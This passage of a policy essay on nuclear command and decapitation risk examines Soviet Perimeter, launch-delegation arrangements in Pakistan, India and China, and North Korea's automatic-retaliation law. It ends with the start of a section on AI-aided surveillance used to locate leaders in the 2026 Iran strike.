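This depends on how much he trusts Perimeter, which has never faced a nuclear attack. If he puts *g* at only 0.2, the threshold is about 68 percent, barely higher than with no backup. The system may be more reliable than that, but he has no way of knowing.

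The formula also leaves out the missiles a leader loses by waiting. Danilevich said that a tenth of the Soviet arsenal would have been enough to inflict unacceptable damage, so a leader who cared only about punishing the attacker could accept heavy losses. The people who managed the missiles were more worried. Surikov told Hines that knowledgeable officials did not believe Soviet forces could ride out an attack and respond effectively, and preferred to strike first in a crisis. Korobushin said that the country had spent billions of roubles on a command system that could launch missiles before the enemy's warheads landed. The system needed only 13 seconds to carry a decision from Moscow to every launch site. Perimeter apparently did not persuade either man that the Soviet Union could safely wait.

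Later Russian doctrine also seems inconsistent with full trust in a backup. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the doctrine allows leaders to consider a first strike after an attack on key parts of the early-warning or command systems.

A more serious objection is that switching Perimeter on is itself dangerous. Because the step feels cautious, a frightened leader may take it on weak evidence. Safety then depends partly on two checks that could fail together. A single nuclear explosion near Moscow, from an accident or a limited attack, could set off the sensors and cut the lines to the General Staff. Technicians would have some time to restore contact during the waiting period, and the crew could refuse to launch, but the crew would be seeing the evidence it had been trained to expect in a real war. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible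 to measure but clearly higher in a nuclear crisis, which is when officials would turn the system on.

I find Yarynich's argument persuasive for false radar and satellite warnings, because those involve no explosion. It is much weaker once even one nuclear weapon has gone off. The argument is also about what Perimeter could do for a leader, and no public record shows a Soviet or Russian leader holding back because he trusted the system.

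### Why keep it secret?

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, although a threat of certain retaliation is most useful when the enemy knows about it. Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), gives three reasons for the secrecy: the Soviets were secretive about everything, they worried that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and they had built it partly "to deter themselves".

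If Perimeter was meant to calm the leaders in Moscow, as Yarynich thought, it could work even if nobody in Washington had heard of it. That would explain why secrecy did less harm than it seems to have done, but not why officials chose it. Habit and fear of sabotage are enough to explain their choice, whether or not anyone in the 1980s shared Yarynich's view.

Soviet officials wanted Americans to believe that retaliation was inevitable. Danilevich said that they repeated at every level that one American nuclear weapon would bring a full response. He admitted that this was propaganda and that the leaders would have met to discuss what to do. Moscow thus publicized a threat it might not have carried out, while keeping secret Perimeter, which would have made retaliation more likely. Hoffman called the secrecy a dangerous mistake.

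The system remained partly secret after the Soviet Union collapsed. When Blair published his account in October 1993, other specialists considered it unlikely but by no means impossible, The Independent reported. Sixteen years later, when Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey answered, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that", according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*.

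### After the Pershing II

Perimeter stayed in service after the INF Treaty removed the Pershing II. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was lavishing resources on modernising it, and Yarynich told Thompson in 2009 that the upgrades were continuing. Thompson believed it was by then on a lower level of alert. Its survival is weak evidence of why the Soviet Union built it, especially since the submarine threat remained, but it suggests that Russian commanders valued it as more than a response to the Pershing II.

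In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, confirmed to the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter was operational. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, warned that the system might become ineffective once the United States left the INF Treaty. New American missiles in Europe could destroy the weapons Perimeter is supposed to launch before it can launch them.

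Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, mentioned the "Dead Hand" in a social media post in the summer of 2025, during a public quarrel with Donald Trump. On 1 August Trump announced that he had responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev was making a threat, and his post is not evidence that Russia had switched the system on or changed how it works.

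## How have Pakistan, India and China answered the same threat?

Pakistan, India and China have all faced an opponent that might kill their leaders before those leaders could order retaliation, and as far as outsiders know, none of them has built anything like Perimeter. Pakistan appears ready to give officers the ability to launch early in a crisis, but nobody has proved that they hold standing authority to launch. India has arranged for someone else to take over if the prime minister dies. For decades, the top leaders of China's Communist Party kept control of both the weapons and the decision to use them, and China now seems to be preparing to launch on warning.

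| | Pakistan | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order nuclear use | National Command Authority, which the army dominates | Political Council under the prime minister | Politburo Standing Committee and Central Military Commission |
| Warheads in peacetime | In parts, stored close together | In parts for most of India's nuclear history | In a central depot, as of 2019 |
| If the leaders are dead | Field commanders can probably launch | An alternate chain of command takes over | No known arrangement |
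| Confirmed pre-delegation | None | None | None |

### What Pakistan's officers can do

The National Command Authority has overseen Pakistan's nuclear weapons since 2000. The prime minister chairs it, but Arceneaux, who interviewed retired officers and officials in Pakistan and India, concludes that military commanders hold the real power. The Strategic Plans Division, a military-led body within the Authority, runs the arsenal.

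Pakistan's public position leaves little room for pre-delegation. According to Frontline's *The nuclear button* (2003), Islamabad maintained that nuclear use would require a unanimous decision by the Authority and that no one person could order it, not even General Pervez Musharraf, who then ruled the country. Taken literally, this rules out an officer launching on his own judgment, but it does not cover what officers should do after a strike has killed the Authority's members.

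Retired officers have described a more flexible system. Mahmud Durrani, a major general who later became national security adviser, suggested in 2004 that military bases hold the authorisation codes, and that junior officers can assemble the codes on their unit commanders' orders. The weapons' locks need a 12-digit code, but technical teams on the bases can probably bypass them. Feroz Hassan Khan, a former official of the Strategic Plans Division, wrote in 2003 that the weapons' custodians must be "technically self-sufficient and capable of launch" even without orders from the Authority. Analysts think Pakistan stores the parts of each warhead no more than ten kilometres apart, so crews could put them together quickly.

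These accounts are good evidence that officers could launch without input from the capital, but weaker evidence that anyone has told them in advance when they may. They are also about twenty years old. Drawing on Khan's later work, Arceneaux writes that a field commander who loses contact during a crisis "appears" able to authorise use himself, and little more is publicly known.

The Nasr, a missile with a range of only 60 to 70 km, makes the question more urgent. Khalid Kidwai, who ran the Strategic Plans Division until 2013, said in 2015 that Pakistan built it because some Indians thought they had found room for a conventional war below the nuclear threshold. He was referring to Cold Start, an Indian plan to seize limited territory quickly and then bargain with it.

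Because its range is so short, a Nasr battery has to wait near the front, where Indian troops could overrun it or jam its radios. The missile may be useless unless its crew has assembled warheads and usable codes before the fighting arrives, but a crew that has both could start a nuclear war if a frightened officer decided to fire. The missile and its purpose are documented, while the pressure on its crew is inferred from geography. How early Pakistan would release the warheads is unknown.

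Arceneaux argues that Pakistan designed its command system to stop an Indian invasion, and that fear for the arsenal's survival had little influence on the design. Pakistan lost half the country in the war of 1971, and its main cities and roads lie close to the Indian border. Khan expected India to break through within one to two weeks. In the two decades after both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, India spent an average of more than $44 billion a year on its armed forces, while Pakistan spent just under $8 billion.

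Kidwai and other officials said all this in public, though, where they had reason to convince India that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons early. A private paper giving the same reason would be better evidence. Khan's requirement that custodians be able to act without orders would also be useful after a decapitation strike. Fear of invasion was probably the main reason for the system, but fear of decapitation may well have been another.

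### Nur Khan and the new army command

Indian missiles struck Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi on the last day of the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. The Pakistani army's general headquarters is in the same city, in the Chaklala area, according to the European Union Agency for Asylum's country guidance (*Pakistan Army*). The air base was itself formerly called Chaklala, and the Strategic Plans Division has its headquarters nearby.

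The strike on Nur Khan showed that India could land conventional missiles within a few kilometres of the people who run Pakistan's nuclear forces. It is much less clear that India meant to threaten them, because the base houses transport and refuelling aircraft, which makes it an ordinary target in an air war. Pakistani commanders might still have concluded that India was threatening them, because they could not know where the next missile would land. A state that fears losing its headquarters during a conventional war has more reason to issue instructions in advance, but there is no public evidence that Pakistan did so.

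Six months later, Pakistan reorganised its high command through the 27th amendment to its constitution, which the president signed on 13 November (Arab News, *Pakistan president signs into law 27th constitutional amendment*, 2025). The amendment made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defence forces as well, abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, and created a commander of the National Strategic Command to oversee nuclear command. That commander must be an army officer appointed in consultation with Munir, according to Himal Southasian, and reports through the army.

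Outside analysts disagree about how much the amendment changed. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) says Munir has full command of the Strategic Plans Division. An article in Asia Times argues that the prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority and that the amendment doesn't transfer the authority to use nuclear weapons to anyone in the military. Both accounts can be right, because the prime minister keeps the formal decision while the army has tightened its already firm hold on the people who would carry it out.

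The amendment's effect on the risk of decapitation can only be inferred. A shorter chain of command under one service should reduce confusion about who is in charge in a crisis, but it also makes Munir and his headquarters more valuable targets unless he has prepared deputies to replace him. The amendment therefore gives Pakistan somewhat more reason to pre-delegate, but it is not evidence that Pakistan has done so.

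### India's alternate chains of command

India's published answer is to pass launch authority to others if its leaders are killed or cut off. On 4 January 2003 the Prime Minister's Office (2003) announced that only the civilian political leadership could authorise nuclear retaliation. A Political Council under the prime minister would decide, and an Executive Council under the national security adviser would advise it and carry out its orders. A new Strategic Forces Command would manage the weapons. The office also announced that the government had approved "alternate chains of command for retaliatory nuclear strikes in all eventualities".

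The Pakistani newspaper Dawn read the phrase "in all eventualities" as a euphemism for a decapitating first strike. It was probably right, because Indian officials told Frontline that an "alternative nuclear command authority" would take charge and retaliate if an attack hit the leadership. Arceneaux describes a chain of command that runs through the prime minister's designated successor. This would keep the decision with politicians, but India has not published the names of the people in the chain or said how far down it extends.

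The successor would have to take India's forces through four stages of readiness: arming the weapons, dispersing them, attaching them to missiles or aircraft, and releasing them to the military. Each stage needs direct authorisation from the prime minister's office. Until at least the mid-2000s, India's atomic energy department kept the fissile cores, its defence research organisation kept the triggers, and the armed forces had only the missiles and aircraft. A strike that disrupted the civilian side badly enough could therefore have left the armed forces without usable nuclear weapons.

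Indian leaders accepted this danger partly because they distrusted their own military. Arun Prakash, a retired admiral, told Arceneaux that civilians feared nuclear weapons would give the armed forces unacceptable political power at home. This worry is surprising because the Indian military has stayed out of politics. But the arrangement was also less risky for India than it would have been for Pakistan. India promises to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. It does not need them to stop an invasion, because its forces are stronger than Pakistan's and mountains protect most of its border with China. If the weapons survive, a successor can take hours or days to assemble them.

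Newer weapons make this arrangement harder to keep. India is introducing missiles sealed in canisters with their warheads already attached, and nuclear-armed submarines have to carry complete weapons. Arvind Gupta, a former deputy national security adviser, expects codes and strict procedures to preserve civilian control. Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang disagree with him about where these capabilities are leading. A submarine cut off from Delhi would need a code, either sent by a surviving successor or already on board. A code on board would give the crew much of what pre-delegation requires. The published doctrine gives no guidance on this, and no Indian government officially updated it between 2003 and 2020 (Ramana and Borja 2020).

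### Why didn't China delegate?

China is the hardest case to explain for the argument that fear of decapitation leads to pre-delegation. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, promised never to use one first, and remained a much weaker power than the United States or the Soviet Union for decades. Yet *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019) found no evidence that its leaders had pre-delegated authority in case they were killed.

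China's leaders had reason to consider delegating launch authority in 1969. After fighting on the border, the Soviet Union massed troops there and in August threatened China with nuclear weapons. On 17 October Marshal Lin Biao, Mao Zedong's chosen successor, put the armed forces on alert and dispersed the leaders around the country. By some accounts, this was the only time China has alerted its nuclear missiles, although they lacked the range to reach a Soviet city. Dispersal protected the leaders without giving anyone else the power to launch. Two years later Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country, and the party accused him of plotting a coup. Leaders who remembered this would have been reluctant to give an officer launch authority, though no known document links the two.

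The party's control goes back to regulations of 1967, which put the missile force directly under the Central Military Commission, whereas the army, navy and air force answer to the Commission through regional commands. The Commission and the Politburo Standing Committee must approve both putting the missiles on alert and any nuclear use. In peacetime, as of 2019, China kept its warheads in a depot tunnelled into a mountain in Shaanxi province and sent them to the missile units only after such an order. Until then, a crew with advance permission to fire would have had no warhead to use.

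China probably has coded locks on its weapons by now, so it could have moved the warheads closer to the missiles without losing control of them. In 2019 it was still storing them apart, even though an enemy could have crippled its retaliation by destroying or sealing off one mountain storage site. Cunningham takes this as a sign that Chinese leaders put strict control ahead of the survival of their forces. How they store the warheads is better evidence of their priorities than anything they might say about their intentions.

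China's leaders instead prepared to ride out an attack. Their missiles move by road, and crews practise living in underground shelters on rationed food and water. Edelman says China has historically invested in deep underground command posts suited to fighting a nuclear war. A sensor network, built from 1974 onwards, detects nuclear explosions. Orders can travel by radio, cable, fibre-optic line or satellite, and an officer can deliver them in person if all these fail.

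Chinese texts also describe an "automated command system" that, unlike Perimeter, only relays orders and information. It allows the missile force's headquarters to send an order straight to a launch company if an attack has destroyed the base between them. People still make every decision, so the system is no use if no leader survives to make one.

All of this depends on China being willing to wait, perhaps for days, for couriers to get through, so it has less need for officers who can fire at once. Too few leaders might survive to send the couriers, but China seems to have gambled that no enemy could be certain of killing all of them and finding every missile.

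This system works poorly for submarines because no courier can reach one at sea. Cunningham thinks this problem may lead Chinese leaders to consider pre-delegation. In 2019 it was unclear whether China's submarines would carry nuclear missiles in peacetime.

### China's move toward launch on warning

In 2019 China had only ground-based warning radars, and Cunningham thought it was probably a decade away from being able to adopt launch on warning. China seems to have moved faster. In its annual report on the Chinese military, released on 23 December 2025, the Pentagon assesses that China "probably made progress" in 2024 toward what it calls an early warning counterstrike, which is similar to launch on warning. The Pentagon expects China to keep training for this through the rest of the decade, according to a passage quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on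 China’s Military*.

According to the report, as covered by the Washington Times (2025), Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. The report also notes that in December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as it would need to do in a counterstrike from silos. It assesses that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles for this role, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). It put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

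If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, an alert after four minutes leaves 26 for assessing the attack, reaching the leaders, deciding and launching. That might be enough for party leaders who refuse to delegate the decision to make it themselves. The alert would help them much less if a missile from a submarine close to the coast hit Beijing first, so China's interest in launch on warning may owe more to a fear of losing its missiles than of losing its leaders. Chinese analysts have long worried about an American disarming strike.

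The change would also weaken the old safeguard. A missile can't launch within minutes if its warhead is in Shaanxi, so China would have to keep warheads on at least some of the silo missiles and rely on locks and discipline to prevent unauthorised launches. Some Chinese strategists doubt that launch on warning is compatible with the promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and others fear a false alarm. The Pentagon describes a capability that China is developing, not a standing policy of using it. If its report leaves out a subject, the Pentagon hasn't necessarily changed its mind. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that the new format concentrates on recent information instead of repeating earlier assessments.

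### What explains the differences?

Narang's 2014 book *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* classifies the smaller nuclear powers by the purpose of their weapons. India and China rely on assured retaliation, which requires only that they can strike back after a nuclear attack. Pakistan uses asymmetric escalation, which threatens early nuclear use against a conventional invasion. In his later essay on command, Narang argues that a state's posture shapes when its leaders hand over the ability to launch, and that they may do so at different times for different parts of the force. The rules for a Nasr battery could therefore differ from those for a missile deep inside Pakistan.

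Arceneaux objects that posture can't explain everything. Britain and India both plan to use nuclear weapons late, yet British submarine crews can launch without a code from London, while Indian forces need one from Delhi. His own theory consists of three questions, taken in order.

| Stronger neighbour able to invade? | Serious threat to the regime at home? | Armed forces largely run their own affairs? | When leaders should release the ability to launch | Case |
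|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not asked | In peacetime | |
| Yes | Yes | Not asked | Early in a crisis | Pakistan |
| No | Yes | Not asked | Late in a crisis | |
| No | No | Yes | In peacetime | Britain |
| No | No | No | Late in a crisis | India |

In the theory, outside threats come first, but only the threat of a conventional invasion counts. Civil-military relations decide the outcome only when a state faces neither that threat nor a domestic threat to the regime, yet they do so in two of his three cases. He reports that the theory predicts nine of ten cases correctly, or eight of nine without North Korea, where information is scarce.

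He also tests the idea that vulnerable arsenals lead to delegation, and finds it weak. India kept tight control of its weapons although two neighbours could strike it quickly with nuclear weapons. Pakistan was concerned about Indian tanks rather than a strike on its arsenal. In Britain, bomber crews already had the ability to use their weapons on their own when politicians began to fear a Soviet strike on the bomber force, and submarine crews kept that ability after the Soviet Union collapsed.

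This is weaker evidence against the decapitation argument than it first appears. Arceneaux combines attacks on weapons and attacks on command into one kind of vulnerability, so he never tests fear of decapitation separately. He also measures the ability to launch, while pre-delegation concerns the authority to do so, and the two can arise at different times. British crews had usable weapons in the 1950s, but the head of Bomber Command received conditional authority in 1962, after the Soviet missiles appeared.

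China in 1969 also seems to fit his theory poorly, although he does not study it closely. It faced a powerful army massed on its border and political turmoil at home, conditions in which he would expect weapons to be released early in a crisis. Lin's alert might count as a first step, but the system China went on to build kept the warheads locked away. Cunningham's explanation, that party leaders had long preferred strict control, fits better. It is also harder to test, because the main evidence for that preference is the system it is supposed to explain.

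## What does North Korea's rule on automatic retaliation say?

North Korea has a published law, dating from September 2022, that provides for automatic nuclear retaliation if an enemy endangers the country's command system. Pakistan, India and China have published no such law. North Korea's constitution does not contain this provision, although several news outlets reported in May 2026 that it had been added. The constitution does let Kim Jong Un delegate the use of nuclear weapons to a central command body.

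### From the 2013 law to the 2026 constitution

On 1 April 2013 North Korea adopted a law on its status as a nuclear weapons state. The law reserved the final decision on nuclear use for the Supreme Commander of the Korean People's Army, a post Kim Jong Un held. The following year the country created a Strategic Forces Command, apparently to operate the weapons, though Nautilus Institute's *DPRK's NC3 System* notes that many questions about the command system remained open.

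North Korea's parliament replaced that law on 8 September 2022. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence analyst, goes through Article 3 of the new law clause by clause in *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia Pacific Leadership Network. The first clause gives Kim "monolithic command" as head of the State Affairs Commission, the top state body, and no longer as military commander. The second creates a nuclear command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to help him make and carry out nuclear decisions. The third applies when an attack by hostile forces places the command system "in danger". In that case "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance.

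In September 2023 parliament also made nuclear policy part of the constitution, according to DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023). That version put Kim in command of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear forces separately. Article 89 of the March 2026 constitution specifically puts him in command of the nuclear forces and says he may delegate authority over their use.

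| Text | Who commands nuclear forces | If an enemy attacks the command system | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 law | Kim, as Supreme Commander | No automatic strike | Not mentioned |
| 2022 law, Article 3 | Kim, as head of the State Affairs Commission | Automatic and immediate strike | Not mentioned; the command organisation assists Kim |
| 2026 constitution, Article 89 | Kim, as chairman of the same commission | Not mentioned | Kim may delegate use to the command organisation |

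The word "may" leaves Kim free never to delegate anything. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) at one point translates it as "should", which would make delegation sound like an instruction. But its side-by-side comparison of the old and new articles has "may", and so does the English text in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*.

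### What the press got wrong

On 9 May 2026 Fox News, citing The Telegraph, reported that North Korea's constitution now required a retaliatory nuclear strike if someone assassinated Kim (Sinkewicz, 2026, *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*). bne IntelliNews' *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike* made much the same claim. The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* quoted the sentence behind the story, but attributed it to "the revised Article 3 of the nuclear policy law", which is separate from the constitution, whose own Article 3 defines who is a citizen.

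The sentence dates from September 2022, when North Korea's state news agency published it in English. The Reuters article *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* (Smith, 2022) quoted it the next day. The 2026 version differs only in small ways, such as "by hostile forces' attacks" where the agency had "owing to an attack by hostile forces". Two people translating the same Korean sentence could easily produce both.

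An expert's interpretation of Article 89 may have contributed to the mistake. South Korea's Unification Ministry, which had obtained the new constitution, briefed reporters on it on 6 May. Kwon (2026), in *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers*, reported Article 89 accurately and then quoted Park Won-gon, a professor at Ewha Womans University, who thought it could allow a nuclear response to proceed automatically if Kim were unable to decide. Bulin, in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, also described Article 89 correctly, but the headline was inaccurate.

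The word "revised" in The News International's report probably refers to the 2022 law itself, which replaced the 2013 law. It could instead mean that North Korea later amended the 2022 law, but no known report gives a date or new wording for such an amendment. If there was an unpublished amendment, it seems to have left this sentence unchanged.

North Korea itself published the constitution in November 2026 on its propaganda website Naenara. The site had taken down the old version in March 2024, after Kim declared the two Koreas separate and hostile states. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* confirms that the published text gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate their use. It says the text lacks two passages that were in the version Seoul had released, one on the cabinet and one on lay judges. The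 Korea Times' *North Korea posts revised constitution online on propaganda website* (2026) describes the cabinet passage as an addition. The two reports conflict on the cabinet passage, but neither reports any change to the nuclear clauses.

### What could "automatically" mean?

Lee thinks the 2022 law describes retaliation by a machine, and that reading delegation into Article 3 goes too far. He expects North Korea to try to build something like Russia's Perimeter in the long term, if its technology allows. But Perimeter's sensors detect nuclear explosions, and an attack on Kim would more likely use conventional bombs or missiles. A machine meant to retaliate for that attack would have to detect that he was dead or cut off, which is much harder to do reliably. Lee himself describes North Korea's early-warning system as weak. Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told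 Reuters in 2022 that such a technical system seemed unlikely for the time being.

A standing order is the more likely explanation. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, which the Washington-based website 38 North published soon after the law passed, describes how one might work. In peacetime, Kim could keep warheads and missiles in separate places under separate chains of command. In a crisis, he would have crews mount the warheads on the missiles, disperse the weapons and wait. If he feared that an attack was about to remove him, he would give commanders a prewritten or prerecorded order to launch the available weapons from set sites at set targets.

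People would still have to send this order and carry it out. 38 North reads the clause on the command organisation as a sign that the law keeps humans involved, but doubts that the survivors are supposed to reconsider the plan. Kim would therefore have made the last real decision before the attack. This arrangement suits a ruler who replaces his senior officers far more often than his father and grandfather did, because he doesn't have to give anyone else the authority to decide on nuclear war. It would fail if a surprise attack killed him before he had given the order.

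Panda suggested that the weapons might instead be released once the First Secretary of the ruling party confirmed that Kim had died in the war. This could look very similar on paper, but the First Secretary could hesitate or lie. He might prefer to negotiate for his own survival, and an enemy might encourage him to.

North Korea may also have no working mechanism for automatic retaliation. According to Panda, the clause was mainly meant to tell Washington and Seoul that killing the leadership would not spare them retaliation. It could do that even if no standing order existed. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, points out that the country's largely symbolic parliament is unlikely to stop the government from changing course, so the law does little to constrain Kim. The law is also weak evidence of what his officers have prepared. Still, it mentions a plan decided in advance,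 and a standing order would be easy to arrange, so a real but untested plan seems more likely than an empty threat. Unlike in the American case, there are no internal papers to check this against.

### How much did Article 89 change?

According to 38 North's *Quick Take* on the constitution, Article 89 very probably didn't change how North Korea commands its nuclear weapons. In this view, the article put into law and publicised, in broad terms, what North Korea already planned to do in a war or after a strike on its leaders. That is plausible, because a government worried about its leader's death would probably plan for it before amending its constitution.

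The same article's claim that the 2022 law probably already included delegated authority is harder to accept. Under that law, the command organisation only assists Kim, and 38 North's earlier analysis found nothing in the law to suggest that launch authority would pass to a successor. The Institute for the Study of War calls Article 89 North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command. The legal text therefore changed in 2026, although North Korea's plans may not have.

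Article 89 doesn't specify when Kim may delegate launch authority. He could sign an order now that takes effect if he dies, which would be pre-delegation, or he could hand over authority during a war while he is still alive. The article also doesn't state any conditions for delegation, or whether the command organisation may pass the authority further down. If Kim dies without delegating authority, Article 89 gives the organisation no authority to launch, and only the automatic clause of the 2022 law would apply.

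The organisation may also be unlikely to outlive Kim. Lee guesses that it includes core members of the State Affairs Commission, the party's central bodies and the military command. These are the people most likely to be in a meeting with Kim, so one strike might kill him and most of them.

Delegating to a central body does little to help crews in the field who lose contact with it either. In February 2026, North Korea displayed 50 new rocket launchers that it claims can fire nuclear weapons. In *North Korea Has A Fog of Nuclear War Problem*, Kelly argues that front-line commanders would quickly lose contact with the capital in a war against American and South Korean forces, and could hardly use such weapons unless they had their own authority to fire. He sees no sign of how Kim would resolve this. Kelly also warns that delegation, besides its usual risks, might tempt poorly paid officers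 to sell a warhead.

The Institute for the Study of War sees a similar problem with mobile missiles, which may survive by moving to remote areas where no order can reach them. It says the option to delegate is necessary but not sufficient. The growing number of dispersed weapons is therefore a second possible reason for Article 89, alongside fear for Kim's life. *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) estimates that North Korea had about 60 to 100 nuclear weapons by July 2026 and could make enough material for 7 to 18 more a year.

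North Korea regularly practises using its nuclear weapons. Han describes realistic simulated strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts, and takes them as evidence of advanced skill in commanding nuclear forces, authenticating orders and handling warheads in wartime. That may overstate North Korea's skill, because a drill can show that Kim's orders reach a launch crew when everything works, but gives little evidence of what the crew would do if he were dead and the enemy were jamming its radios.

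### The threat to Kim

South Korea has spent more than a decade preparing to strike the North's leaders with conventional weapons. Under Kill Chain, a plan it began developing around 2012, it would strike first if a North Korean nuclear attack appears imminent, targeting the missiles and possibly the senior leadership. Under a second plan, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, South Korea threatens to strike the leadership and main military facilities in response to an attack. President Yoon Suk-yeol, who took office in May 2022, publicly emphasized Kill Chain anew and funded stealth fighters and submarine-launched missiles for it.

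The United States contributed to the decapitation threat. It has simulated strikes on the North Korean leadership in joint exercises with South Korea, according to Davenport. In 2017 the Trump administration privately reviewed and updated war plans for a decapitation strike, according to a book by the journalist Bob Woodward that Smith's report cites. Both countries say they do not seek to change North Korea's government by force.

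In his speech on the 2022 law, Kim cited Kill Chain to justify having nuclear weapons in general, so the speech isn't direct proof of why the law has an automatic clause. He also had an interest in presenting his arsenal as defensive. But the clause itself is about attacks on nuclear command, and Lee believes it was meant to deter the massive punishment plan. Fear of decapitation is better documented in North Korea than in Pakistan or China.

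The timing only loosely fits the idea that decapitation threats led to the automatic clause. South Korea was already developing Kill Chain when North Korea passed the 2013 law, which had no such clause. The threat may have given Kim a motive by then, but he may have lacked the missiles and crews to carry out a launch plan decided in advance. Lee describes the 2022 law as the step from developing nuclear weapons to operating them.

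American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela on 3 January 2026, and in February an Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, during a joint operation with the United States. Commentators that year, including bne IntelliNews, described North Korea's constitutional change as a reaction to such operations. The automatic clause predates both events by more than three years, so neither can explain it.

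Maduro's capture and Khamenei's death could explain Article 89, because parliament amended the constitution on 23 March 2026, within weeks of Khamenei's death. But according to 38 North, the amended text probably combines changes made at several sessions since 2021. The 2023 version lacked the sentences on nuclear weapons, so parliament could have added them at any time between then and March 2026, including before Maduro's capture. No public North Korean document explains why parliament added them.

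North Korea's handling of the text also suggests that Article 89 was not an urgent warning to Washington. In 2022 the state news agency announced the automatic clause within about a day. In 2026 North Korea kept the full constitution offline for more than seven months after adopting it, and the outside world learned of Article 89 from Seoul. Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, makes the argument more cautiously, telling The News International that Iran was "the wake-up call" but that the policy may have existed before. The attack on Iran may well have frightened Kim without causing him to write either rule.

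### A trigger that is easy to meet

Under the 2022 law, an attack that places the command system "in danger" is enough to trigger automatic retaliation, even if Kim is alive and in contact. The attack does not have to be nuclear. Cheong Seong-chang of the Sejong Institute, a South Korean research centre, told Dawn that the law publicly justifies nuclear use in any military clash, including in response to non-nuclear attacks. In 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, Panda interprets the warning as covering cyberattacks that cut Kim off from his forces.

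An ordinary air campaign could meet this condition on its first day. American forces usually begin by attacking an enemy's communications, and North Korea may well send conventional and nuclear orders over some of the same cables and radio links. Pilots who bombed a telephone exchange to slow the artillery could endanger nuclear command without knowing it.

A power failure or a broken cable alone would not meet the condition, because the law requires an attack by hostile forces. But a crew cut off during a war, like the crew Narang and Panda describe, might mistake such a fault for an attack, and the law includes no procedure for checking.

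The law doesn't specify who decides whether the command system is in danger. If Kim is alive and in contact, he presumably decides. Otherwise, the decision falls to whoever holds the prepared order, who then has only one response available. 38 North points out that a plan fixed in advance offers little or no flexibility. An attack that damaged one headquarters could therefore set off the same strike as an attempt to destroy the whole government. In 1968, Lyndon Johnson's advisers removed a similar feature from the American instructions because they thought it dangerous.

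Other parts of the law allow Kim to use nuclear weapons even earlier, if a fatal attack on "important strategic objects" appears to be "on the horizon". 38 North takes this to include an attack on the leadership. South Korea's Kill Chain plan has a similar condition. If Kim feared a strike and ordered his crews to mount warheads and disperse, South Korean officers could see this as preparation for a launch and ready their own missiles. That would confirm Kim's fear, even though each government regards its own plan as defensive.

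The public wording may be vaguer than the real instructions, since a government benefits from keeping its enemies unsure exactly how far they can go. The secret operation plan could require several confirmations that Kim is dead before anyone sends the order, or it could repeat the law word for word. American and South Korean commanders would not know which when choosing targets in a war.

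## What can AI add to a strike on leaders and command systems?

An attacker who wants to prevent retaliation has to find the enemy's leaders, follow them when they move, work out which communication links matter, and disable both the leaders and the links at nearly the same time. AI helps most with finding people, because modern surveillance collects far more data than analysts can review. It is much less useful against a leader in a deep bunker or a backup link that the attacker has never noticed.

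Most of the recent evidence comes from Iran. On 28 February 2026, Israeli aircraft killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and several of his top commanders at the start of a joint campaign with the United States. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war is evidence only about how vulnerable leaders can be and how conventional forces behave when given instructions in advance. Much of the press reporting on the strike also relies on unnamed Israeli officials, who had reason to exaggerate how much their intelligence services knew.

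### Finding the leaders

Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years before the war, according to The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation. One camera showed where the bodyguards of senior officials parked near Khamenei's compound. Algorithms added each guard's address, working hours, commuting route and usual assignment to a file, so the arrival of certain guards could suggest who was inside. Israel also used social network analysis, a mathematical way to examine who is in contact with whom, to find people who were more important than their titles suggested.

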